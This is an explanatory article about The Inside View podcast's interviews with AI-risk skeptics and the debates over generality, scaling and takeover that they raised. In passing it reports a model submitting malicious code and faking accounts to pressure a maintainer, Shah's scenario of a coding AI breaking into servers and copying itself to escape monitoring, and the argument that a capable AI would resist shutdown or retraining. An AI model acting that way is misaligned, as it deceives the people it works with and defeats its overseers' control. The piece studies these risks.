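# The Inside View podcast's interviews with skeptics of AI existential risk

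## The podcast, its host and the skeptics he interviewed

The Inside View is a podcast in which Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, interviews people about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI). An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most of Trazzi's guests take the risk from AI seriously, and many work on reducing it. But between 2022 and 2024 he also published conversations with researchers and builders who thought the danger was small, badly described, or not a reason to slow AI development.

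The podcast's title comes from forecasting, where an inside view is a prediction based on the details of a problem and an outside view is one based on how similar cases turned out. On the podcast's website, Trazzi says his goal is a place "where people discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI". Guests don't have to be worried about that risk, but they do have to explain what about neural networks, brains or writing software makes one outcome more likely than another. Pointing out that people have wrongly predicted technological doom before isn't enough, because that is an outside view.

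Before the show settled on its subject, its episodes covered crypto art and how to build a €25,000 computer for machine learning. A 2022 episode called "Scale is All You Need" featured Ethan Caballero, then a master's student at Mila, Montreal's AI institute. Caballero was the most vocal advocate at Mila of scaling, which means improving AI models by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data and computing power. The next two episodes featured people who disagreed with him.

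As of November 2025, the newest episode in Trazzi's podcast listing was a conversation with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, dated 23 August 2024. In September 2025 Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, asking the company to halt development if its competitors did the same, and he stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting, The SF Standard reported in *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). His 22-minute documentary about the protest, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (2026), came out the following January.

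### The argument the guests were answering

Two more terms are necessary here. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, though some of Trazzi's guests deny that the idea makes sense. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The case for x-risk from AI exists in many versions, and most of them run roughly like this:

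1. Companies will build AI systems that match and then exceed people across most intellectual work. This could happen quickly, because such systems could do AI research too. Recursive self-improvement is the name for AI helping to build better AI, which then does the same again.
2. Developers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it line by line. They train it on examples and rewards, and what it learns to pursue may differ from what they meant. Nobody has a method that reliably prevents this in systems more capable than their makers.
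3. A very capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, since a shutdown or a round of retraining would keep it from reaching them. People could lose control of it, and if it is capable enough they could lose control for good.

Worry about losing control of AI has spread well beyond the people who first raised it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned of a real risk of capabilities racing "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

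Each step depends on the one before, so a skeptic needs to refute only one. A skeptic can also accept all three and still reject the usual advice to slow AI down or regulate it before the danger is obvious. That advice depends on further judgements about what would be lost by delaying and how much evidence should come first, and several of Trazzi's guests objected to those judgements. The argument also leaves out misuse, meaning harm done by people using AI, so someone who finds an AI takeover far-fetched may still worry about what criminals will do with the technology.

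Some disagreements over x-risk are partly about what words mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Two people who expect much the same future can therefore give different values of "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability of doom.

### The skeptical episodes

"Skeptic" is also a loose label. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses "AI risk skepticism" to mean doubt about the ways AGI might threaten people, or the belief that the risks are unfounded. That definition fits some of these guests better than others, and "optimist" would suit Joscha Bach or Emil Wallner at least as well. The backgrounds and topics given here come from Trazzi's show notes introducing each episode.

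| Guest | Background | Episode | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake Richards | Assistant professor at McGill University's neurological institute and school of computer science; core faculty member at Mila | 2022 | That AGI is a coherent concept, and that AI good at one thing will become good at everything |
| Raphaël Millière | Philosopher of mind and cognitive science, at Columbia University at the time | 2022 | That scaling alone leads to human-level AI |
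| Christoph Schuhmann | Co-founder of LAION, a non-profit that released an open dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs | 1 May 2023 | That slowing down or regulating generative AI would help |
| Breandan Considine | Doctoral student in computer science at McGill, building tools that help programmers reason about code | 4 May 2023 | That an AI could readily take over the world |
| Joscha Bach | Cognitive scientist and AI researcher | 8 September 2023 | That delaying AI would lead to a better future |
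| Emil Wallner | Co-founder of palette.fm, a service that colorizes black-and-white pictures; formerly at Google Arts & Culture | 20 February 2024 | That AI will improve itself without diminishing returns, and that guardrails should come before strong evidence of danger |

The two professional academics, Richards and Millière, challenge the first step, the arrival of very capable general systems. The people who build things mostly object to the takeover scenario or to the policy advice. The six offer the least direct challenge to the middle step, that goals are hard to specify.

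Two guests come closer to challenging it. Irina Rish, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, said in 2022 that people could solve alignment by what she called AI parenting, and she did not want to slow AI progress. Aran Komatsuzaki, a lead researcher at the open-source collective EleutherAI, expected alignment to be much like other machine-learning problems, though he granted that deception by models was still a difficulty. Trazzi recorded Komatsuzaki's episode in June 2022 but did not release it until July 2023. Neither guest is clearly a skeptic. Both expected scaling to bring a lot of progress, and Rish organized a series of workshops on it under the heading "maximally beneficial AGI".

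How these guests were chosen affects what one can conclude from their interviews. Richards had appeared in a meme, a "political compass" of opinions about AGI. When people on Twitter asked who was the edgiest person at Mila, his name drew more likes than Caballero's. Millière had written popular Twitter threads against what he called scaling maximalism, the view that scaling, with little change in design, is enough to reach human-level AI. Bach had just briefly debated Connor Leahy, an earlier guest who is very worried about AI, and Trazzi wanted to continue the discussion at greater length. Wallner was a friend of Trazzi's and one of the show's paying supporters. The two were talking every day about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, so Trazzi decided to record their discussion and then, in his words, "proceeded to confront him about AI risk".

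### How Trazzi drew out the disagreements

The conversations are long, with Bach's running to almost three hours and Millière's to more than two. Schuhmann's is the exception at 32 minutes, and it was conducted not by Trazzi but by Alan Chan, a doctoral student at Mila and a friend of the podcast. With Millière, Trazzi began by asking what AGI means, worked through the objections, and then asked what would convince him that scale is all we need. The conversation with Richards ended on what would change his mind about scaling and about existential risk. Wallner took over as interviewer partway through his episode, and by the end he had changed his view on one point about misuse.

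The question about what would change a guest's mind is probably the most useful part of the series. If a guest says only that today's AI lacks real understanding, nobody can check the claim. Richards and Millière both named results that would change their minds. They did this in 2022, before ChatGPT, so we can compare later AI systems with their answers.

Trazzi also published write-ups of both interviews, consisting mostly of quotations, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), two discussion sites where many readers are worried about AI. He wanted readers to be able to "steelman" the skeptics, or state their arguments at their strongest, and to find the cruxes, the points on which a disagreement depends. He suggested that readers who knew machine-learning researchers do the same with them. His model was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and well-known skeptic, whose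 2019 debate with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell he thought had taught many LessWrong readers something. He also asked commenters to bear in mind that they were reading intuitions from a podcast, a fair request that also applies to anyone now judging the guests' predictions.

In the notes to the Considine episode, Trazzi gives a more diplomatic reason for such invitations. He wants people with different inside views to talk to each other so that the AI community can "coordinate more effectively". He adds that he disagrees with many of Considine's assumptions but finds him articulate, and that Considine's position helps explain what software engineers and symbolic reasoning researchers think of deep learning.

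One reader of the Richards write-up on the EA Forum thought its purpose was too narrow. Trazzi had written about finding the cruxes that would convince skeptics to take the risk seriously. The commenter replied that a better reason to talk to skeptics was that they might be right and the worried readers wrong, and added that the community had a problem if anyone felt unable to say so on the forum. Trazzi answered that he had felt no pressure to keep quiet, and that talking to several skeptics had already made him notice things he had not properly considered, including places where arguments about alignment might be wrong or overconfident. But he also said that he had not meant to suggest that the skeptics might be right, and that his aim was to demonstrate a way for the machine-learning and alignment communities to have a constructive conversation.

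Trazzi recorded two series of shorter interviews under the slogan "change my mind", in which he was, at least formally, the one to be persuaded. The slogan comes from a popular street-debate format in which someone makes a claim and invites passers-by to argue against it. At Mila, the claim was that scale is all you need. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, it was that existential risk from AI is greater than 10%. Considine's episode grew out of the Mila series. He was on his way out when he sat down and talked for two hours. Trazzi's camera ran out of battery, so part of the video is AI-generated footage, which Considine agreed to. Schuhmann's interview belongs to the NeurIPS series.

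Because of the 10% threshold, a skeptic who rejects the claim has to be at least 90% confident that no such catastrophe will happen. Finding a particular argument for x-risk unconvincing does not by itself justify that much confidence.

### How common the skeptics' views are

A long interview can show how someone reasons and exactly where they disagree with the argument, but surveys are better at showing how many others agree. The handful of guests, whom the host found through memes, Twitter threads and friendship, are far from a representative sample. The usual reference point is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace, who had been on the podcast the year before, and colleagues. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used it as the human benchmark in November 2026. The survey's median answer to the question about extinction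 or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents to the same survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. So when Trazzi took the claim to NeurIPS, anyone there who thought 10% too high shared that view with many of the respondents, perhaps a modest majority. Opposition to slowing down now seems less common. More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, as Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

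*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, which could mean that skeptics have not heard the argument for existential risk. A survey can't show whether that is true of a particular skeptic, so someone has to ask. Richards had heard the argument and could tell Trazzi at which point he stopped believing it.

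## Arguments from theory: Blake Richards against general AI

Richards rejects the first step of the argument for existential risk, the arrival of AI that is good at nearly everything. In the 2022 interview he told Trazzi that a theorem proves AGI is impossible, if the term means a system "literally good at anything". He then qualified this so heavily that the theorem adds little to his case, which rests mostly on a hunch that AI systems will specialize. By 2023 he was making a different argument, that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, would have good reason to keep us alive.

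### The no free lunch theorem

Under the no free lunch theorem, all learning algorithms (procedures that turn examples into predictions) do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible task, with each task counted equally. An algorithm that does better than another on some tasks must therefore do worse than it on others.

To see why, suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each labeled 0 or 1. A learner has seen that A's label is 1 and must guess the other two. The unseen labels can take four combinations, and the table gives the scores of three ways of guessing.

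| True labels of B and C | Repeat the seen label (guess 1, 1) | Predict its opposite (guess 0, 0) | Guess 1 for B and 0 for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0, 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Any guess about B is right in exactly two of the four rows, and so is any guess about C. Every predictor therefore averages 50%, whatever its strategy. The same reasoning applies with a thousand unseen inputs.

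But the 50% depends on giving all four rows equal weight. If all labels in this world are the same, only the first row can occur, so repeating the seen label scores 100% and predicting its opposite scores 0%. The tasks people care about have similar but messier regularities. A learner that exploits them can beat its rivals on all of those tasks and do worse on tasks nobody will ever set.

Richards knows this, and told Trazzi that the set of all possible tasks includes "some really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs an AI to do, and that for the tasks we might want done "we don't have a mathematical proof". He called humans a proof of concept for human-level generality, and he wouldn't rule out a system somewhat more general than a person. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, explained his disagreement with Richards about AGI in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022). But when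 a reader complained there that people misinterpret the theorem, Byrnes answered that Richards does not make that mistake.

### Specialists and generalists

Richards still claims that no single system will do everything we want from AI. The examples he gave Trazzi were predicting how proteins fold, managing traffic, manufacturing new materials, and chatting about your grandmother's latest visit. He expects good but separate systems for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation. The theorem does not support this prediction, which Richards offered as an intuition that he suspects Yann LeCun shares.

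Many readers first saw the argument in Trazzi's LessWrong write-up, which cut the quotation off just before the part about humans. One commenter called the claim that AGI doesn't exist "disappointingly stupid". The commenter took "general" to mean whatever humans can do that machines can't, and so thought that a definition under which humans aren't general didn't address the worry. Another reader then posted the missing passage and pointed out that Richards allows for AI with at least as much generality as people have. The reply was that this was still an extremely poor argument, because Richards had ruled out only something that nobody ever cared about. Trazzi agreed that it was unfortunate he had cut the quotes from their context, and he published the whole exchange, including his own questions.

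The full version shows that Richards wasn't confused on this point, but it also makes the theorem seem less important to his argument. When Trazzi asks why he expects separate systems, Richards doesn't mention the theorem. He talks about what happens when people train neural networks, and how much learning one thing helps with another. That is an empirical claim, which tests of AI models can settle better than mathematics can.

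Byrnes thinks Richards is picturing the wrong kind of AI, one that engineers have trained for a particular task, as was typical of machine learning in 2022. Byrnes has in mind an AI that works out how to build whatever a task needs. If you ask it to fold proteins and it doesn't know how, it downloads AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. If AlphaFold doesn't exist, the AI starts reading papers and tries to invent it.

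Byrnes asks whether the young mathematician John von Neumann, given the literature on biology and machine learning, a cluster of computers and 30 years, could build a state-of-the-art system for folding proteins. His answer is "maybe", and he says the same about a robot traffic guard and a factory for new materials. Figuring out what sort of system would solve a problem, and then building it, takes much the same abilities each time, even though knowing about proteins doesn't help with directing traffic. So Byrnes puts the words "building a system for" in front of every item on Richards's list, and it no longer seems obvious that one AI couldn't do them all.

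This is also an intuition, and it supports only a "maybe." But according to Byrnes, the two men agree that an AI can do anything a human brain can do. If so, Richards needs a reason to think AI would stop short of what von Neumann's brain could do, and the specialization of today's systems isn't obviously one.

Byrnes also doesn't require one mind to have every talent. If his artificial von Neumann couldn't write advertising copy, it could train an AI modelled on the advertising executive David Ogilvy and ask it for help. Richards had himself pointed out that a society can be fairly good at both art and science because different people specialize in each, and he wondered to what extent anyone would call such an arrangement an AGI. Byrnes would "absolutely 100%" call it one.

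The disagreement here is partly about the word "general". Byrnes uses it in the sense that allows exceptions, as in "in general, Boston has nice weather". The theorem rules out only an intelligence that is general without exception, as a general proof is, and the argument for x-risk doesn't need one.

One LessWrong commenter also questioned the comparison with human specialists, arguing that people specialize because their brains are limited, so an AI with twice the capacity needed to master one field could master two. On this view, a "humankind-level" AI could be a great risk even if a human-level one might not be.

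### Self-improvement and manipulation

Richards uses specialization to dismiss two parts of the usual takeover story, one of which is recursive self-improvement. He says an AI that is good at writing AI code might produce one that is even better at it, but the new one would still only be good at writing code. Runaway improvement would require each new version to be smarter in general, and he doesn't accept that step ("that's where I get off the train"). He does accept that people will keep getting better at producing AI systems with the help of AI.

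He also imagines the coding AI writing other AIs that are good at other things, which seems to concede more than he acknowledges. If each generation of coders makes better AIs for chemistry, persuasion and military planning, the collection as a whole becomes more capable in all of those areas, even if every member is a specialist. To avoid this conclusion, Richards would have to argue that a better coder doesn't build better specialists, and he doesn't make that argument in any of his published quotations.

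The alignment researcher Rohin Shah read Trazzi's selection of quotes on the EA Forum and wrote that he agreed with all of them but didn't see why they should make anyone skeptical of x-risk. When another commenter pointed him to the passages on self-improvement and manipulation as ones he might dispute, Shah still mostly agreed. He accepted that a better coding AI need not be better at anything else, but he denied that this rules out a runaway feedback loop. In the loop he describes, more ideas lead to more output, which leads to more "people" (presumably AI workers), who produce more ideas. This doesn't require any single system to become brilliant at everything. He also thinks the risk doesn't depend much on such a loop, as long as AI systems become significantly more capable than humanity by some route.

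In the other part of the story, the AI outwits the people trying to control it. Richards says you would have to create an AI that specializes in outwitting people, because one that is really good at programming is unlikely to be particularly good at manipulating people. The commenter who had prompted Shah replied that language models already showed strong potential for both writing code and persuading people.

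Shah found it plausible that the first coding AIs would be poor manipulators, but doubted they would need to be good ones. A coding AI could break into servers that nobody watches closely and run copies of itself there, and the copies could learn and plan. To do this, it would have to understand that people were monitoring it and would object to its goals, which requires much less than a human-level grasp of manipulation.

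In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). The attempts were "unsuccessful", according to a passage from the institute's technical paper that Willison quotes on his weblog. Because the same model submitted the code and attempted the manipulation, the incident counts against Richards's idea that manipulation would take a separate, specialized AI. Because the attempts failed, it doesn't count against his doubt that an AI good at programming would be any good at manipulation.

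### Misuse as the greater danger

Richards fears two things "far more than AI doing its own bad thing": people using AI for bad purposes, and systems that reflect and amplify society's faults. In tweets that Byrnes quotes, he found it "kinda funny" to worry about a future superintelligence when "dumb AI" already had so much power over people's lives. He suspected that half the worry's appeal, especially for people in technology, was that it let them avoid hard questions about the present.

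Byrnes shares the concern about misuse but says it is no argument against the danger of out-of-control AGI. Nobody would accept being told to stop worrying about future sea level rise because heart disease is killing people now. If anything, he expects the two AI problems to be linked. For example, large trained models are hard to inspect, which makes both recommendation algorithms and out-of-control AGI harder to deal with.

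This is a good answer to the taunt about tech people, but a weaker one to another of Richards's tweets. There he argues that irresponsible use of dumb AI is much more worrying than superintelligence because it is much more likely this century. Time and money are limited, so that is a legitimate reason to prioritize one over the other. Byrnes concedes this in a footnote, where he imagines Richards putting the chance of catastrophe at one in a gazillion. He replies "Bingo!" because their real disagreement is over that number.

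A year later, Richards returned to the question of priorities in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), written with Agüera y Arcas and two others. They compare the case for making the prevention of extinction from AI a global priority with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. They point out that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. They want some research on extinction from AI to continue, but they don't want the risk ranked with pandemics and nuclear war.

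The comparison with Pascal works only if the probability is tiny. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, which is high enough to take seriously without assuming infinite stakes. So Richards and his co-authors need a separate reason to think the probability is far lower.

### Complementary niches

Their reason comes from ecology. Richards made this argument in an *Economist* article, "Fears about AI's existential risk are overdone", which ran next to one by Yoshua Bengio, who was more worried. He explained it again that November in an interview on the Super Data Science Podcast, *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines)* (2023).

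By then, Richards still didn't believe in AGI as a single measurable thing, but he had come to expect AI systems "broadly good at most of the things" on which we would measure a person's intelligence, because the models kept improving and there was plenty of data. This concedes much of the specialization argument, since such a system could be competent at both programming and persuasion. He also thought it possible, maybe likely, that misaligned AI would soon do things with very negative consequences. He called his real disagreements with worried colleagues relatively small. He disagreed with them about the scenario of a rogue superintelligence killing or enslaving all of humanity, which he considered "a pretty wild hypothetical".

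Richards thinks many people misunderstand natural selection when they assume that an AI which aims to survive and reproduce will try to dominate us or wipe us out. Natural selection, he says, mostly favours species that find a niche complementary to those around them. Two species fight for dominance when they occupy the same niche, and AI doesn't occupy ours. It depends on people to generate its electricity, mine its raw materials and make its chips, and he argues that a superintelligence would see this and protect us. Richards and colleagues compare this dependence to our need for the plants that produce oxygen. They add that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and argue that current AI does none of these to us.

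They also deny that the more intelligent species always wins. When plants diversified in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere, which may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed many species more intelligent than plants. But this example is awkward for their own case, because the plants had no need to compete with the animals they killed and the deaths were a side effect. Much of what alignment researchers fear is harm caused as a side effect of some other goal.

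Richards and colleagues accept that this protection could end if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data center construction were all automated. They write that a superintelligence could then perhaps decide that humans are "superfluous or a drain on resources" and kill us. They think this is a long way off, because robotics advances much more slowly than software, and that people can intervene at each major step towards it. They respond to the objection that an AI could talk people into building what it needs by proposing that we train people and develop software to counter AI manipulation, as we already do for phishing.

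Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this reasoning as a "checkpoints for intervention" argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, though they do not attribute every premise to Richards. They are unconvinced by the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because it would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion, hack into weapons facilities and store backups of itself in many places. They think deciding not to build one is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognize a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate. No lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

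That is a strong reply to the idea that people could easily step in, but a weaker one to the claim about dependence. An AI that made a fortune by trading would still have to pay people to run the power stations, so it would have a motive to keep them alive until machines could replace them. But it could need people and still control them, as humans control the crops and livestock they depend on. An AI that preserved us on its own terms could therefore still be an existential catastrophe.

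Richards also assumes that the AI has a particular goal. He defines intelligence as the ability to adhere to a norm, whatever the norm, and his cooperative superintelligence follows a norm of survival and reproduction. An AI with some other goal might value its survival only as a means to that goal, or only for as long as the goal requires.

Byrnes had pressed him on this in 2022, starting from Richards's own research. Richards studies how the brain learns by adjusting itself to reduce a loss function, a measure of how badly it is doing. Byrnes asks what happens if that research succeeds and engineers can copy the brain's learning methods. They could train the copy to pursue almost any goal. The program AlphaZero, which learns to play chess, would learn to lose with superhuman skill if it were given a different reward function. Byrnes thinks human friendliness comes from innate drives in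 the hypothalamus and brainstem, which an AI would lack unless somebody put them in. He says nobody knows which loss functions would produce a brain-like AI that works for human flourishing, or even one that is definitely not trying to exterminate us, and he accepts that there may be none. Ecology can't answer the question either, because an AI's developers choose its loss function, not natural selection.

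The possibility of superintelligence makes Richards more confident that AI will cooperate, and he told the Super Data Science Podcast that he fears "dumb AI systems" much more than superintelligent ones. His example is the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a simple machine that ends the world by setting off its bombs automatically when Russia is attacked. An automated system like that is an existential risk by the usual definition, so Richards is a skeptic only about rogue superintelligence.

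His policy advice follows from this fear. He would start with voluntary audits by outside agencies, like those in finance, and make companies legally liable if they skip an audit and someone gets hurt. He wants heavy government regulation where AI could kill people. He would also like military AI to only supplement human decisions, though he doubts this limit will last.

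## Evidence from tests of AI models: Richards and Millière on scaling

Richards's prediction that AI systems will specialize and Millière's doubts about human-level AI both depend on what happens when engineers train bigger models on more kinds of data. In 2022 Millière followed deep learning closely and admired its progress, yet Trazzi wrote that Millière "completely disregards" existential risk. Trazzi attributed this to Millière's doubts about whether deep learning could produce understanding, generalization and compositionality (the ability to combine known parts in new ways).

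### Millière's case against scaling maximalism

Researchers track a language model's training by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. If the model gives the correct word a probability of one half, its loss on that word is 1 bit, and if it gives one quarter, the loss is 2 bits. A scaling law relates the average loss to the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power. The loss falls smoothly as these grow, and this regularity is a large part of scaling's appeal.

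Millière complained that people discuss these curves as if they plotted size against intelligence. They plot size against prediction error, which he called at best a proxy for a rather narrow kind of intelligence. If a model's average loss falls from 2.0 bits to 1.9, it may have learned to do arithmetic or become better at guessing place names, and nobody can tell which from the number. Nobody can find the point on the curve where human-level intelligence begins, either. DeepMind ran into a version of this problem with Gato, a model that both Millière and Richards discussed with Trazzi. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the paper that introduced Gato, reported that the model's loss on data held back from training did not track how well it performed its tasks.

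Improvement in prediction can still be informative even if it is a poor proxy for other abilities. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, noted that steady improvement in prediction goes along with sudden jumps in abilities such as arithmetic and multistep reasoning. This supports his warning against extrapolating from the prediction curves, but it gives no reason to think the jumps will stop before human level.

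His next objection was that "scale is all you need" is false if taken literally. The models that had made people believe it included PaLM, a language model, and DALL·E 2 and Imagen, which make pictures from text. All of them needed at least small changes to their architecture, the design of the neural network. Gato needed a new way of turning text, images, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints into one sequence that a transformer could process. (The transformer is the architecture behind most modern language models.)

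This is correct, but few people rely on the literal version. Millière described some of the changes as minor tweaks. If current models are only a series of minor tweaks away from human-level AI, and thousands of researchers are looking for them, the need for those tweaks won't delay it much. To establish a longer delay, he would have to show that some of the missing changes are large or hard to find.

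He also pointed out that, given the no free lunch theorem, every learner needs some inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions about which patterns to expect. The dispute is therefore over how much a model needs to have built in. Millière thought this was the main disagreement between Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning.

One LessWrong reader thought this was a strange reason to dismiss existential risk, since it amounts to saying that the AI industry isn't reaching its own goal fast enough. Another replied that the position made sense for someone who cares a lot about nearer problems and doesn't expect the goal to be reached within a lifetime, though that defence works only if the limitations last.

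### Coffee in a strange kitchen

Millière described the limitations using a scale from the AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The lowest level is local generalization, which means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the program has never seen.

Broad generalization means handling a wide category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the programmers didn't foresee. Chollet's examples include a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Each step is easy enough, but the beans could be in the freezer, or the machine might take only pods, and there are too many such possibilities to prepare for one by one.

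Extreme generalization is the open-ended adaptability that people have, and Chollet reserves the word "generality" for its human-centred form.

Language models in 2022 were hard to place on this scale. GPT-3 and PaLM could often do a task they hadn't been specifically trained for after seeing a few examples in a prompt. Millière suspected that Chollet still wouldn't count this as broad generalization. The models' training text contained plenty of arithmetic, for instance, so an arithmetic problem was not a new kind of task.

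A related worry is that models may lack compositionality, the ability to recombine what they know. Anyone who understands "the cat chased the mouse" also understands "the mouse chased the cat", though that happens much less often. A model that relies on which things usually appear together may get the first right and the second wrong. If models can learn to recombine from enough varied examples, scaling could fix the problem. If they can't, more data will only widen the range of combinations they have already seen. Carroll mentions a workshop Millière organized on compositionality in *Raphaël Millière on How Artificial Intelligence Thinks*.

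On whether he was moving the goalposts, Millière told Trazzi that one can consistently admire a system and discuss what it can't do, and that researchers who want progress have to do both. He thought models were becoming more general but hadn't reached the extreme generalization of humans.

### Richards on architecture, data and Gato

Richards also thought that scale was necessary but insufficient. He said that people would always have to choose the training data carefully, and that systems whose architecture suited a problem would beat those that didn't. He called it silly to credit scale alone for GPT-3 and DALL-E, because they depended on transformers and diffusion models, which he said were from the previous five years. (A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise step by step.) He bet that some new variation on the transformer would bring another step change.

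Rohin Shah agreed with most of what Richards said, but he expected that an older architecture could have matched GPT-3 with far more parameters, data and computing power, though nobody would have trained it yet because of the cost. If he is right, a better architecture reduces the scale needed to reach the same performance. Trazzi thought Richards would accept this as a matter of economics but wasn't sure he would accept it in principle.

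Richards's evidence for specialization concerned transfer, which is when training on one task improves performance on another. He said that language models transferred impressively to other language tasks, but that nobody had convincingly shown transfer to arbitrary tasks. He added that DeepMind's data on Gato showed better transfer from training within a domain than from training across all tasks.

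Gato is a single network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. To measure transfer, DeepMind kept four tasks out of its training and compared smaller versions of the model trained on different data. One had trained on everything else, one only on tasks from the same domain as the new task, and one only on images and text, while a fourth had no prior training. DeepMind then trained each version on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task.

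| New task | What DeepMind found |
|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a moving cart | Training on everything worked best, followed by training on the same domain |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | The same order, with a smaller gap |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Training on the same domain came close to the maximum score, so other data brought no visible gain |
| Boxing, an Atari game | The version with no earlier training did best |

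Training across domains beat training within one domain on two of the four tasks, and training within one domain had no clear advantage on any of them, which differs from what Richards described. He would have been right to say that relevant data helps more than irrelevant data. Training on images and text alone didn't help with the pole task and made the assembly task worse, though it helped with the apples task, perhaps because that task's world looks more like a photograph.

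A LessWrong commenter noticed the discrepancy and advised against drawing strong conclusions from the experiment, or from Gato in general. The commenter also pointed out that Richards's claim is trivially true if the number of training examples is fixed, because adding other examples then means removing relevant ones. The caution is sensible, since the experiment involved only four tasks and a small model.

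Another result in the paper better supports Richards's position. A network of Gato's full size that DeepMind trained only on Atari beat the average human score on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. But Gato had to fit hundreds of other tasks into the same number of parameters, so the gap may reflect limited capacity. One machine-learning researcher on LessWrong saw little benefit in training one network on all the tasks, and compared Gato to a cloud storage folder containing many separate models and a script that chooses which to run.

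*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) similarly concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network between tasks. Later evidence is less favourable to Richards. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent built on a model that handles both language and images. The agent learned to move objects, navigate, play video games and operate software, and it beat or closely matched specialized systems on many benchmarks. It also succeeded 83% of the time at finding and picking up an object in simulated scenes it had never seen, which is one small step of Wozniak's test.

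### Learning from distant consequences

Richards told Trazzi in 2022 that AI systems also couldn't do long-term credit assignment, which means connecting an action to effects that come much later, such as a month afterward. The problem is especially bad in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player who moves at random dies almost at once, so it never finds out which early moves would have led to a reward. Researchers at Uber got around this by having the program return to promising points and explore from there.

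Trazzi explained in the comments that Richards had mostly been describing his own lab's research and hadn't offered the problem as evidence that powerful AI systems are hard to train.

Shah agreed that reinforcement learning mostly failed at this when a system started from scratch, but he doubted that powerful AI has to learn that way. People or other AIs could tell a system which of its actions were useful, so it wouldn't have to wait for the outcome. Trainers could reward good reasoning instead of good results. A model could also learn to plan just by predicting difficult material, since people don't do their long-term planning by trial and error either. He even thought an AI could plausibly be powerful without long-term reasoning, depending on the definitions.

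### What would change their minds

Millière said it would give him pause if massive models, with minimal changes to the transformer architecture of 2022, reached human level on some of the hardest benchmarks of the day. He named ARC, BIG-bench and Winoground. ARC is Chollet's set of puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one. BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 varied tasks, and Millière specified human-level results on all of them. Winoground tests compositionality by having a model match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in a different order.

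Richards would accept that scale might be all you need if "weird silly behaviors" disappeared as models grew and nobody could find any, however hard they tried. This would have to happen without changes to the architecture or to the way people feed data to the model. He first ruled out only "radically" changing these things, then took the word back, which made his condition stricter.

### The conditions in late 2026

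ARC now has three versions, and Millière meant the one that Chollet's ARC Prize organization calls ARC-AGI-1. Two people who took its private test scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each score 98.5%. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results* for October and November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
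|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

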